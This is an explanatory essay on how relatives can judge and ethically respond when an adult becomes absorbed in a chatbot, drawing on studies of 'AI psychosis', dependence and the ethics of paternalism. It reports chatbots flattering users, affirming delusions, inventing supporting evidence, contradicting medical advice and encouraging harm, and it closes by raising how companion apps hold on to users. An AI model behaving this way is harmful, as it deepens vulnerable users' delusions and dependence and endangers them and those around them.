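# What outsiders can ethically do when a loved one is absorbed by a chatbot

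## How people become absorbed in chatbots

An adult is absorbed in a chatbot when attachment to it, or belief in what it tells them, crowds out sleep, work or other people. Their relatives, partners and friends are outsiders because they take no part in the conversations. They have to judge how serious the absorption is, whether to intervene at all, and what they may ethically do to someone who has not asked for help.

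Anthony Tan, a technology founder, had written a master's thesis on how people grow attached to AI companions. In September 2024 he began discussing philosophy with ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot. As Tan recounts in *Surviving AI Psychosis*, he was soon spending one to two hours a day on a moral theory that humans and machines could share, and ChatGPT endorsed every connection he made. He came to feel essential to humanity's survival. Friends knew he had a project and encouraged it, but he kept the details to himself until he could perfect them. That December he sent several of them paranoid messages. His roommate and another friend persuaded him to go to the hospital, where he spent about three weeks in a psychiatric ward. While there, he was convinced for a time that a robotic therapy cat was plotting to kill a fellow patient.

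### What counts as an AI companion

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses as a friend, partner or confidant, whether or not a company sold it as one. Some products are built for this, including Replika and Character.AI, which lets users talk with fictional characters, romantic partners and mentors. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,028 adults matched to the UK census. A third had turned to AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT accounted for 68% of this use, and purpose-built companions for only 5%. A worried husband who checks his wife's phone may well find no companion app, because she may be confiding in the same assistant she uses for email.

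The change from practical to personal use is usually gradual. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose a sequence based on case reports and earlier papers, but they have not measured it. It begins with schoolwork or office work. The user finds the chatbot useful and comes to trust it, and the conversation drifts toward feelings, health or philosophy. Users who do not fear judgment share odd ideas that they would keep from a colleague, and the human-sounding replies encourage them to treat the program as if it had a mind.

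### How absorption grows

People become absorbed in chatbots partly because chatbots are always available, even at three in the morning. This matters more to people who are lonely or stressed. Talking through the night also means losing sleep, which makes it harder to stay in touch with reality. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist whom Hart (2025) interviewed for *Chatbots Can Trigger a Mental Health Crisis*, considers time the biggest single factor, since the people in trouble spend hours with chatbots every day.

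There is little evidence that memory across chats draws people in, though it is also often suspected because a chatbot that recalls earlier conversations seems to know its user. In a four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned participants to models with or without access to their earlier conversations. Participants noticed the difference, and memory made the model seem slightly more like a friend (about 3 points on a 100-point scale), but it had no effect on most outcomes. A warm manner had a larger effect. Participants even thought the warmer models remembered them when those models had stored nothing.

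Another factor is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. It comes largely from training, because developers adjust their models toward answers that people rate highly, and people tend to rate agreement highly. Olisaeloka and colleagues cite research in which leading models validated users 50% more than humans did. Chatbots also make up plausible falsehoods, so a user with a strange theory may get both praise and invented evidence for it.

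Psychiatrists gave ChatGPT 79 statements that a person with psychosis might make and 79 ordinary ones for comparison. According to The Washington Times (2026), every version they tried gave inappropriate answers at a high rate, and the free version did worst. Models differ, though, and change quickly. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, a study of patient records, cites simulations in which GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model, did particularly badly in long conversations, while the later GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge a delusional premise. A relative who has read about the worst transcripts therefore can't assume that their loved one is getting the same replies.

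In the last step, the person withdraws from people who disagree. Friends and relatives argue back, and compared with a chatbot that rarely does, they can come to seem slow or hostile. Each skeptical friend who drops away leaves one less person to question what the chatbot says. Few cases go as far as one summarized in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026), in which a 19-year-old in a first episode of psychosis made a chatbot named "Noah" his main confidant. He called it "the only person that understands me." Its replies supported his fear that all chemicals are poisons, and he stopped taking his medication, which made his illness look resistant to treatment for a while. He improved with a long-acting injection, advice about his chatbot use, and renewed contact with other people.

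### Attachment and conviction

Absorption takes two forms, which call for different responses. One is attachment, in which the chatbot matters to the person as a friend or partner. The other is conviction, in which the person values the chatbot as the source of a discovery, a mission or a secret, and has come to hold a new belief about the world. A conviction is a delusion if it is false and the person holds it despite contrary evidence.

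Kirk and colleagues studied the early stages of attachment in a trial. They adjusted one model to five settings between cold and very warm, and participants talked with their version for five to ten minutes every weekday. The warm versions were more engaging at first but lost most of that advantage within the month. Participants' sadness at the end of conversations still rose, and it rose faster with the warm versions. About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers interpreted this pattern as an early signal of dependence, meaning reliance that a person cannot easily reduce and that displaces sleep, work or other people. For every 11 people who discussed emotional matters with a warm model instead of politics with a cold one, one extra person showed the pattern. These are questionnaire ratings after short sessions, not evidence of serious harm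 such as a ruined marriage, but they suggest that a person can keep seeking a chatbot's company after the pleasure has faded.

Absorption can also take the form of a conviction. Olisaeloka and colleagues retell the case of an Ontario man who opened ChatGPT to help with his son's assignment and within three weeks was certain that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula. He had no earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but he grew paranoid and could hardly sleep or eat.

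Telling an attached person that the chatbot is only a program may achieve nothing, because they may already agree. They stand to lose company, and Vasan compares the end of such a bond to a breakup or even a bereavement. A mathematician could check the claim made by the man with the formula, although a true delusion will persist after the check. His sleeplessness and paranoia may also need a doctor's attention soon, whereas fondness for a chatbot does not. Many cases involve both attachment and delusion. Abesadze and colleagues describe an analysis of 391,562 messages from people in delusional spirals, in which romantic bonds with the chatbot appeared alongside beliefs that it was sentient and that the user had special powers.

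### How many people are affected

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). It estimated that in a given week 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap somewhat. Because ChatGPT has so many users, The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* put the number at risk in the hundreds of thousands each week.

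These figures are counts of signs, and OpenAI compares the difficulty of detecting them to screening for a rare disease. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a condition and a test is right 99% of the time. Among a million people, the test will correctly flag 99 of the 100 who are ill and wrongly flag 9,999 who are not. OpenAI does not publish the error rates readers would need to correct its estimates for such mistakes. A weekly share also cannot show whether the same people are counted every week or new ones are. Most importantly, it cannot show that ChatGPT caused any of these signs, since people who are already psychotic or suicidal also use chatbots.

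Later estimates come from hospital records. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* searched Vanderbilt University Medical Center's records from December 2022 to April 2026 for chatbot conversations that had made psychosis worse, and found a prevalence of 0.013%. The paper finds that this converges with OpenAI's estimates, but the similarity may be a coincidence, because the Vanderbilt figure covers patients whose clinicians recorded a harmful conversation, while OpenAI's covers users whose messages its system flagged within a single week. PsyPost reports that researchers in Denmark searched notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and identified 38 for whom chatbot use appeared to have had harmful consequences, most often delusions, suicidality or self-harm. Both searches will have missed people, because some clinicians don't ask about chatbots and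 some people never see a clinician.

### What controlled studies show about benefit and harm

Most people who use a chatbot for company come to no obvious harm, and the comfort they report is real, at least for the moment, but it may not last. Researchers at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting with another first-year student they did not know, chatting with "Sam," a chatbot the team had designed to be an ideally supportive friend, or writing a single sentence in a journal. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that students felt less negative after talking with Sam than after journaling. But by the end, chatting with Sam had done no more to reduce loneliness than journaling had. Only the students who had texted a fellow student were less lonely,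 by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

Trials with other comparisons have not found a lasting gain either. After four weeks, Kirk and colleagues saw no discernible difference between warm and cold models in loneliness, depression, anxiety or general well-being, although the warm ones lifted people's mood right after a conversation. Participants who spent the month discussing their feelings ended with marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. The three-week trial in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people to chat daily with a companion or to play word games. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), it found no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. Four weeks later, the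 word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

The trials don't support the idea that chatbots cure loneliness, and they provide little evidence that ordinary use harms people. They are less useful for understanding absorption because they had ordinary people use chatbots only briefly each day. No ethics board would let researchers assign someone six hours of use a night, so the evidence on heavy use is observational. In a four-week experiment with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages, *How AI and human behaviors shape psychosocial effects of chatbot use* found no significant effect of the type of chatbot or conversation, but participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes.

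In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed Character.AI users for much longer, surveying 1,182 people and reaching 439 of them again about a year later. Those who stayed heavily engaged spent less time with other people in person and reported lower well-being. However, the links were small, and the researchers measured engagement, time with others and well-being all at the second survey, so lower well-being may have come first and led people to use the chatbot heavily.

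People with the fewest alternatives might gain the most from chatbots. Elizabeth Dunn, senior author of the Vancouver trial, makes this point about isolated older adults, who have fewer chances for company than students on a campus. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a non-randomized study of 291 older people living alone, in which frequent users of an AI smart speaker were less lonely after two months. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three randomized trials with 190 participants in total, and the result was compatible with anything from a large benefit to a large harm. An outsider who wants a housebound father to give up his chatbot therefore cannot assume that he would lose nothing.

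### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

Journalists and some clinicians call the severe cases "AI psychosis," though this is not a diagnosis. Psychosis normally means a cluster of symptoms that includes hallucinations and disordered thinking, but these cases consist mostly of delusions. James MacCabe of King's College London told Hart that the word "psychosis" may be a misnomer.

Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, regard AI psychosis as a familiar illness in a new medium. Earlier patients believed they were receiving secret messages from the radio, and later from the television. Carlbring and Andersson concede that chatbots, unlike books or films, converse and can therefore affirm a delusion. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, doubts that a chatbot could bring on psychosis in someone with no other risk factors, but adds that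 people may not know they have such risk factors.

In the published cases, the chatbot's effect can rarely be separated from other possible causes. One 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother after GPT-4o assured her that she was not crazy. She had also gone without sleep and was taking prescription stimulants. Abesadze and colleagues report that her symptoms returned when she kept using the chatbot after stopping antipsychotic medication, so either could explain the relapse. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man with drug-induced mania whose chatbot then supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. In his own case, Tan lists exams, a crush, several sleepless nights, a cannabis edible and an earlier, milder breakdown, but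 he still gives ChatGPT a central role because the content of his delusions came directly from months of conversation with it.

Dolan (2026) reports in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* that 61% of the cases at Vanderbilt were in a first episode of psychosis. People in this early phase may be especially easy to sway, or the developing illness may lead them to the chatbot, which Olisaeloka and colleagues consider equally plausible. The University of California, San Francisco reports in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that its psychiatrists and Stanford scientists plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records. This should at least show whether the illness or the chatbot use came first.

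The serious disagreement is over whether a chatbot can make a well person ill. The claim that it can worsen an existing illness is much less controversial, and it gives a family enough reason to take an interest in the conversations before the disagreement is settled. If the illness came first, though, it may continue after the person stops using the chatbot.

### What an outsider can see

Tan's friends heard about a grand philosophical idea, but not how many hours went into it or what the chatbot's replies contained, and they saw no unmistakable sign until the night he went to the hospital. Outsiders mostly see what happens around the conversations, such as lost sleep, changed moods, or a person who stops coming to dinner. A love affair or depression can look much the same. Even OpenAI, which has the messages, says that signs of risk can be subtle, scattered over many messages or buried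 in ordinary talk.

Outsiders also have no general right to stop an adult from talking to a chatbot all night or believing what it tells them, even if they are that person's spouse or parent. Parents can, however, set rules for a child's phone.

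## Judging from outside how serious the situation is

An outsider can judge the situation by how the person's life has changed since the conversations with the chatbot began. The fairest comparison is with the same person six months earlier, because people differ in how much company they want. An outsider should look first for immediate danger, then for delusion, then for dependence, so that whatever could do harm soonest is ruled out first. If none of these fits, the person is probably a contented user. These four situations are a working guide, not diagnoses, and they overlap. A dependent user may also be deluded, and a user who is dependent or deluded may also be in danger.

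### Four situations and their signs

The signs of immediate danger are talk of suicide or of hurting someone, preparations for either, and days without sleep or food. Such talk may be a tiny part of what a person writes. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the chat logs of 19 people harmed by chatbots and confirmed suicidal thoughts in only 69 of more than 390,000 messages. One of the 19 came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees had to die, and later died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Delusions about an enemy call for particular caution, because the supposed enemy may be a relative. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (Nielsen and Osler, 2026) recounts the case of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025 after ChatGPT repeatedly affirmed his belief that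 she was poisoning him. In the United States, people worried about someone else can call or text 988, the national crisis line (Gavin, *AI and psychosis*).

Stopping psychiatric medication is also a danger sign, although a relapse may take weeks to show. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists the case of a woman with well-controlled schizophrenia who, according to a relative, stopped her medication after a chatbot told her she didn't have the illness. Ragy Girgis, a Columbia University psychiatrist interviewed for the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, thinks this is probably more common than the cases that reach the newspapers.

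A person with a delusion often gets angry at anyone who doubts their discovery or mission. Sooner or later, they act on the belief. Another of the 19 users tried to found a church and wrote at length in the voice of a prophet.

Dependence shows when the person tries to stop chatting. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who called themselves addicted to chatbots. Of the 197 that mentioned symptoms, 55.3% described constant preoccupation, which an outsider may not notice. Outsiders can more easily see conflict with other activities (32.0%), failed attempts to cut back (22.8%) and distress when the person could not chat (19.3%).

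A contented user may talk to a chatbot every evening, and even love it, but still sleeps, works and sees people, and can miss a day without distress. One participant in *Large Language Lovers* (2026) said an AI relationship had made them more social with humans. Some people lose interest without anyone stepping in. When Zhang and colleagues surveyed 439 Character.AI users a second time, 108 had stopped using it. Those who had used it most intensively were less likely to have stopped.

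### Why hours mislead

The number of hours someone spends with a chatbot is easy for a family to count, but it may fit any of the four situations. Tan was spending only one to two hours a day on his moral theory in the autumn before his hospital stay, while a programmer may talk to a chatbot all working day and be well. The World Health Organization's criteria for gaming disorder, which Shen and colleagues use as a model, set no number of hours. A person meets them by losing control over the activity, putting it ahead of other interests, and continuing despite the damage, usually over 12 months. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) similarly distinguishes frequent from problematic use among teenagers.

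Displacement, meaning what the person has given up, is a better measure than screen time. Zhang and colleagues found that time spent with other people in person mainly accounted for the link between heavy engagement and lower well-being. Once they controlled for that time, engagement had no statistically significant link to well-being. An outsider therefore has reason to ask about missed dinners before screen time.

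Outsiders can look for changes in the person's sleep, work, finances, use of medication and contact with other people. Warning signs include missing shifts, spending savings on an invention that the chatbot praised, and no longer seeing a friend who used to argue with them. A retired man who lives alone may have no job or regular visits to give up, so his daughter will learn more from his sleep and medication than from his social life.

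Girgis lists excessive time with a chatbot among the warning signs, and considers it unlikely that someone can spend many hours with one without some part of their life suffering. Long hours are a good reason to look more closely, especially when they fall at night.

### Reliance without visible harm

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 reliance behaviors, such as deferring to the chatbot on emotional questions, separately from 35 harms. The researchers applied both lists to 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika. At least one reliance behavior appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but harm appeared in only 10.5%. The most common behavior was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion. Only five conversations included a statement that the user no longer needed to talk to other people, and only one showed the user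 returning compulsively to the chatbot.

Nguyen and colleagues count reliance as overreliance when it is compulsive or exclusive, or when it erodes the person's autonomy. Affection alone does not qualify. Their figures probably understate harm, because a user who has lost a job may never mention it to the chatbot. The two lists also overlap somewhat, because the list of harms includes "dependency".

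Shen and colleagues instead sort self-described addicts by what draws them in. They assigned 125 cases to escapist roleplay, 86 to companionship and 13 to what they call epistemic rabbit holes, where people are drawn in by information and ideas. The first group matters to outsiders because its members are absorbed in stories and may not love the chatbot or believe anything strange. Thirteen cases are too few to say much about the last group, and people with a firm delusion are unlikely to post about it as an addiction.

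The vocabulary varies between papers. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), which is about software engineers, uses "dependence" for repeated use that may still serve the person well and "addiction" for a breakdown of control. A relative who reads that someone is "dependent on AI" should check what the writer means by it.

### Telling an unusual belief from a delusion

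Clinicians consider how firmly a person holds a belief, how the person responds to contrary evidence, and how the belief affects their life. Girgis describes a scale of conviction from 0 to 6. Scores of 1 and 2 are typical of ordinary unusual ideas, 3 to 5 mark a problem short of delusion, and 6 means complete conviction. *Understanding delusions* (Kiran and Chaudhury, 2009) similarly distinguishes a delusion from an overvalued idea, which is an unreasonable belief that the person still doubts a little. An outsider can test for doubt by asking what would change the person's mind. "If a mathematician found an error" is a reassuring answer, provided the person would accept the mathematician's verdict.

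Nielsen and Osler are skeptical of checklists because a delusion may lack any one of its textbook features, including certainty, and the same features can describe religious faith or a conspiracy theory. According to *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions*, American psychiatry's diagnostic manual tries to deal with religion by excluding beliefs that other members of the person's culture or subculture ordinarily accept. That exclusion is hard to apply to beliefs about chatbots. Plenty of healthy people suspect that a chatbot might be conscious, so a wife learns very little from hearing her husband say so, though she would learn more if he quit his job to protect it.

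*Extreme Overvalued Beliefs* describes the simplest approach as looking for other evidence of a psychotic disorder, such as hallucinations or disordered thinking. Such symptoms would settle the question, but their absence is less reassuring than usual because the chatbot cases consist mostly of delusions.

The effect on the person's life does not neatly separate delusions from overvalued ideas either. According to *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs*, people with overvalued ideas may sacrifice relationships and assets to them without being delusional. The family can leave the diagnosis to a clinician. If someone is losing their marriage and savings over a belief, the situation is serious whether or not the belief is a delusion.

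Girgis urges people to act before conviction becomes complete, arguing that a complete delusion can be treated but not reversed. Some people do better than that suggests. The Pulitzer Center describes a man named Jim, who had never experienced psychosis or mania before he fell ill while talking to the chatbot Grok. A few months later, he had recovered. Girgis might reply that Jim is still vulnerable to a relapse.

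### What users and relatives each report

The most direct evidence on what users and the people close to them notice comes from *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers analyzed reports submitted between August 2025 and February 2026 through the website of the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. The group had received 137 responses from users and 100 from people close to a user. After discarding duplicates and responses with too little detail, the researchers had 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand accounts. Close relatives wrote 40 of the second-hand accounts and partners 27. Pairs of clinicians marked each feature in the reports as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent. A third rater settled disagreements, and only features marked "present" counted.

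The raters found delusions in 102 of the 185 reports (55.1%). In 50 of those 102, the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs. Grandiose beliefs appeared in 56.9% of the delusional cases and persecutory ones in 34.3%, and the most common theme was that the AI was conscious. About a fifth of all reports mentioned a hospital admission, and four relatives or friends described a suicide. Only 22.7% mentioned intensive use, meaning use for most waking hours or repeated sessions that ran overnight or for at least eight hours, although others may have left it out. These figures don't measure how common such harm is, since only people who already blamed a chatbot filled in the form.

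Users and outsiders described the harm quite differently:

| Feature present in the report | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Loss of sleep | 18.9% | 12.2% |
| Compulsive use | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |

The gap for isolation is 53.9 percentage points. Perhaps absorbed people cannot see what is happening to them. People who have lost insight no longer recognize their beliefs as a possible symptom, so they are badly placed to report that loss. In support of this explanation, patients in *Involving relatives in relapse prevention for bipolar disorder* valued relatives partly for information about an episode that the patients themselves lacked.

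But relatives may also report the worst cases, or misjudge the ones they see. Etienne Brisson, who runs the Human Line Project and co-wrote the paper, began by messaging people on Reddit who had described similar experiences. He told Michigan Public (2026) that the first ten or so replies described six deaths or hospitalizations. A relative may report isolation when the person has withdrawn only from that relative.

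The figures don't show which reading is right, because the two groups described different people. The users were younger (median age 30, against 38), and more of them used Character.AI. Someone in the middle of a delusion is unlikely to fill in a form about the harm it has done, so the first-hand group probably includes more people who have regained some insight. The wording of the questions may also have affected the results, since the form for relatives included a direct question about whether the person had isolated themselves, which makes a "yes" more likely than an open question would.

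Outsiders also missed some problems. They seldom mentioned compulsive use and almost never mentioned that the chatbot had encouraged harm, presumably because they had not read its replies. Outsiders can therefore judge withdrawal fairly well from what they see, but they have to ask the person how they feel and what the chatbot has told them.

Even trained raters found these judgments hard. The paired clinicians agreed about delusions in 70.8% of reports before the third rater stepped in. Cohen's kappa was 0.52, which means they achieved about half of the agreement possible beyond chance. The clinicians had only short written accounts, whereas a spouse has known the person for years. But a spouse also has no training and has a stake in the answer.

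### How observers go wrong

An outsider who finds a romance with a machine absurd may mistake it for an illness. Nielsen and Osler complain that people apply the term "AI psychosis" to everything from contact with angelic beings to falling in love with a chatbot. Participants in *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) hid their relationships from friends and family so that nobody would call them delusional, and one person in *Large Language Lovers* told their adult children that the AI was for business. A participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) said the worst part of the relationship was being unable to tell anyone.

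Keeping a romance with a chatbot secret is weak evidence of illness. Hiding the amount of use is stronger evidence, and American psychiatry's proposed criteria for internet gaming disorder include deceiving others about time spent playing.

Someone who glimpses a chat can also mistake fiction for sincere belief. A woman in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* told her AI companion that she was pregnant. Her idea was that the child could keep it company when she went back to the real world. The message alone would look like a delusion, but her reasoning shows that she could tell the fiction from reality. Nguyen and colleagues excluded 41 transcripts because they consisted of roleplay, which doesn't necessarily reflect the user's real state of mind.

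A family that disapproves of chatbots may still be right that a relative's use is a problem. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), one participant reported that family and friends complained about their chatbot use, which is little evidence of a problem by itself. Another said that because of Replika they no longer saw the need for friends. Whatever the family thinks of chatbots, that is a sign that Replika had displaced friendships.

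The opposite mistake is to take mania for enthusiasm. Mania is a state of abnormally high energy and mood, and in its early days the person may seem happier and more productive than they have been for years. *Bipolar I disorder* cites earlier research in which relatives were relieved to see a patient so cheerful, and so reported manic symptoms to doctors less often. The families interviewed for the paper itself found mania disruptive and talked about little else, so relatives do not always miss it, but they may notice it late. Caregivers in *Lived experiences of bipolar disorder and family caregiving in Pakistan* first put the signs down to the ordinary stress of study or work, and one became alarmed only when a young man grew aggressive and slept less. *Informal carers’ experiences of mental health services*, a review of earlier reviews, similarly found that carers of people with various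 mental illnesses were often the first to notice a change, but commonly misread it and sought help only in a crisis.

A chatbot makes it easier to mistake mania for enthusiasm because it supplies a respectable explanation. The person seems to be up all night because they are writing a book, starting a company or, as Tan's friends believed, working on philosophy. The best clue is how much sleep the person needs. An enthusiast who works until four is tired the next day, while someone in a manic episode may sleep three hours and feel no need for more. Fast, unstoppable talk, reckless spending and sudden irritability also suggest mania.

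### An ambiguous case

P1, a participant in a study by Nguyen and colleagues, treats a chatbot named Alaric as her romantic partner and has given it a place in an imagined family. She has told it that it kept her alive. She feels guilty for not making more time for it, and is hurt that it no longer sends her flowers and poems. She has asked it why she keeps feeling so bad. Alaric has comforted her and encouraged her to see a doctor if her health gets worse. Suppose her sister learns all this.

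The remark about being kept alive comes first. It may refer to a crisis long past, but her sister should ask her directly whether she is thinking about suicide now and, if so, whether she has a plan. If she has a plan, this is an emergency and the other questions can wait.

If she is safe, her sister should next find out what she believes about Alaric. Her guilt does not show that she is deluded, since Namvarpour and colleagues found that users who knew a companion was artificial still felt guilt and grief over it. How she describes the flowers is better evidence. If she talks about them as part of a story that she and the program used to tell, she knows that Alaric is artificial. If she is certain that someone sent them and that a company is now keeping him from her, and she cannot be persuaded otherwise, her sister should suspect a delusion and involve a clinician.

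Dependence is harder to judge. Her guilt about neglecting Alaric suggests she can stay away, which is evidence against dependence. Her sister could ask what happened the last time she tried to use the app less, how she is sleeping, whether she still goes to work, and whom she has seen this month. It also matters whether she followed Alaric's advice about the doctor. If she has stopped seeing friends and wants to cut back but cannot, she is dependent, even if Alaric has been kind to her.

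If the rest of her daily life is normal, she may be a contented user who is unhappy for some other reason, such as her health. She would then be talking to the chatbot about her troubles, and her sister would do better to ask about those troubles.

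## When interfering with an adult's choice is justified

Adults may marry badly, lend money to a cousin who is unlikely to repay it, or refuse an operation, and their relatives usually have to accept these choices even when they are right to worry. *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws* (Pope, 2004) describes a presumption in Western law and ethics against interfering with another person's liberty. Other considerations can outweigh this presumption, but anyone who wants to interfere must justify doing so.

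For an outsider, the case has four premises:

1. The chatbot use is harming the person, or soon will.
2. The attachment or belief is not fully the person's own choice.
3. The outsider can reduce the harm.
4. The step is the least intrusive one that would work.

Outsiders need much less justification to talk to a loved one about their chatbot use than to interfere with it. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is never a sufficient reason to compel them, but is a good reason to reason with them, persuade them or beg them to reconsider.

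### Soft and hard paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with someone for their own good. Soft paternalism overrides only choices that are uninformed, coerced or otherwise not really the person's own. Hard paternalism also overrides choices that are informed and free. In *Harm to Self* (1986), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg accepted soft paternalism and rejected hard paternalism. As Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg thought that a person's life belongs to them, so they must be the one to decide what to risk as long as nobody else's interests are directly involved.

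Arneson considers an absolute ban on hard paternalism fanatical. Paternalism ranges from seat belt laws, which take very little freedom from drivers, to theocratic governments that dictate almost every choice. If the good at stake is enormous and the interference slight, Arneson would allow interference even with a fully voluntary choice. An outsider who agrees can sometimes justify interfering without showing that the loved one's choice is less than fully voluntary. They still have to show that the interference is slight, and taking away an adult's phone for a month is much more intrusive than requiring a seat belt.

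Feinberg was writing about criminal law, and Arneson notes that he took no position on how private individuals should treat each other. A brother can't fine or imprison anyone, so his interference is usually milder than the state's. But no judge reviews what he does with his sister's laptop, and she may have to live with him afterward. It seems reasonable to hold families to the same presumption.

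### Harm by whose standards

Families sometimes call something harmful because they dislike it. Mill complained about people who treat conduct they find distasteful as an injury to themselves. A son embarrassed by his mother's romance with a chatbot may sincerely believe it is bad for her. If she says she is happier, he has little basis for disputing it because, as Mill argued, even the most ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can.

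This objection is weaker when the person has lost something they value. A woman who wants to sleep but stays up with a chatbot until five is worse off by her own standards. The case is less clear for someone who used to love parties and now gladly spends the evening with a chatbot, because people's tastes change for all sorts of reasons. An outsider has a stronger case for interfering when the person still minds the loss, or when the loss would damage almost any life, such as losing the money for rent.

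The harm may also be uncertain. In *On Liberty*, Mill describes a man about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, with no time to warn him. Anyone may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". But Mill allowed this only when the danger is certain. When there is only a risk, the man must judge whether it is worth taking, and others may only warn him. The harm from heavy chatbot use is nearly always a risk rather than a certainty. Mill made exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and anyone whose "excitement or absorption" keeps them from reflecting fully. But absorption in the sense used here does not always stop a person from reflecting.

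Harm to other people is a separate reason for acting. Mill argues that when a man's extravagance leaves him unable to pay his debts or support his children, others may hold him to account for failing his creditors and his family, but not for the extravagance itself. A wife who moves her wages out of a joint account so that her husband cannot spend them on an invention is protecting herself and the children, so she does not need a theory of paternalism to justify it. Being sad or ashamed about his chatbot does not give her the same kind of claim, although Mill would let her reproach him for unkindness.

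### Capacity and voluntary choice

Nobody simply decides whom to love or what to find convincing, so the second premise can't require that a person chose one from scratch. It is more useful to ask about the decisions that follow from the attachment or belief, such as staying up all night, resigning from a job or refusing a drug.

The legal test is whether the person has capacity to make the particular decision. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, adults are presumed to have capacity. A person lacks it if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a decision. Before concluding that someone lacks capacity, others must take all practicable steps to help them decide, which could include finding a setting where they feel comfortable. The most important rule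 for worried relatives is that nobody may treat a person as unable to decide "merely because he makes an unwise decision" (Chantler, 2021, *A Practical Guide to Assessing Mental Capacity*).

A strange decision can be a reason to look into how the person reached it. *Weak Paternalism*, on The Victorian Web, distinguishes a decision from its consequences. A decision may be impaired because the person did not realize the danger, as when a man starts across a bridge without knowing it is unsafe, but a clear-headed choice can also have bad consequences. If a man gives away his savings, his brother knows something about the consequences but still has to find out whether the man understood what he was doing.

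Feinberg's idea of a voluntary choice covers more than capacity. In Arneson's summary, a choice is less than fully voluntary if the person made it under duress, in an emotional state unsuited to clear thinking, without careful consideration, through faulty reasoning, or because of a mistake about a relevant fact. Almost no choice is perfect on every count, so Feinberg asked only that a choice be "voluntary enough", and he demanded more when the possible harm was greater or harder to reverse. By this standard, an impulsive decision to buy a year's subscription to a companion chatbot is voluntary enough, but an impulsive decision to give up insulin is not.

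An outsider who fears the outcome can abuse this sliding scale by raising the standard until no choice passes. Pope warns that writers who fail to separate soft from hard paternalism may endorse a hard measure as soft. A family can guard against this by looking for evidence of impairment that doesn't depend on the outcome they fear. They might ask whether the person has slept, what he believes will happen, and whether he can state the main objection to his plan.

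Families often say that the person will thank them later. This matters little under Feinberg's theory, which concerns the quality of the choice the person is making now. Arneson gives the example of a young smoker who knows that older people tend to regret having started, and chooses to smoke anyway. The same would apply to someone who knows they may one day regret their years with a chatbot.

If a family can't tell whether a choice is voluntary, it may be able to delay the choice. Feinberg's *Legal Paternalism* (1971), as quoted in *Mill versus Paternalism*, allowed the state to intervene temporarily to find out. A family can do the same on a smaller scale by asking someone to wait a week before sending a resignation letter. The delay has to end, though, and there is no longer a reason for it if the person turns out to know what they are doing.

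### How companion apps hold on to users

An outsider may argue that the person's choice is not their own because the chatbot has manipulated them. The best evidence of manipulation is how companion chatbots respond when users try to leave.

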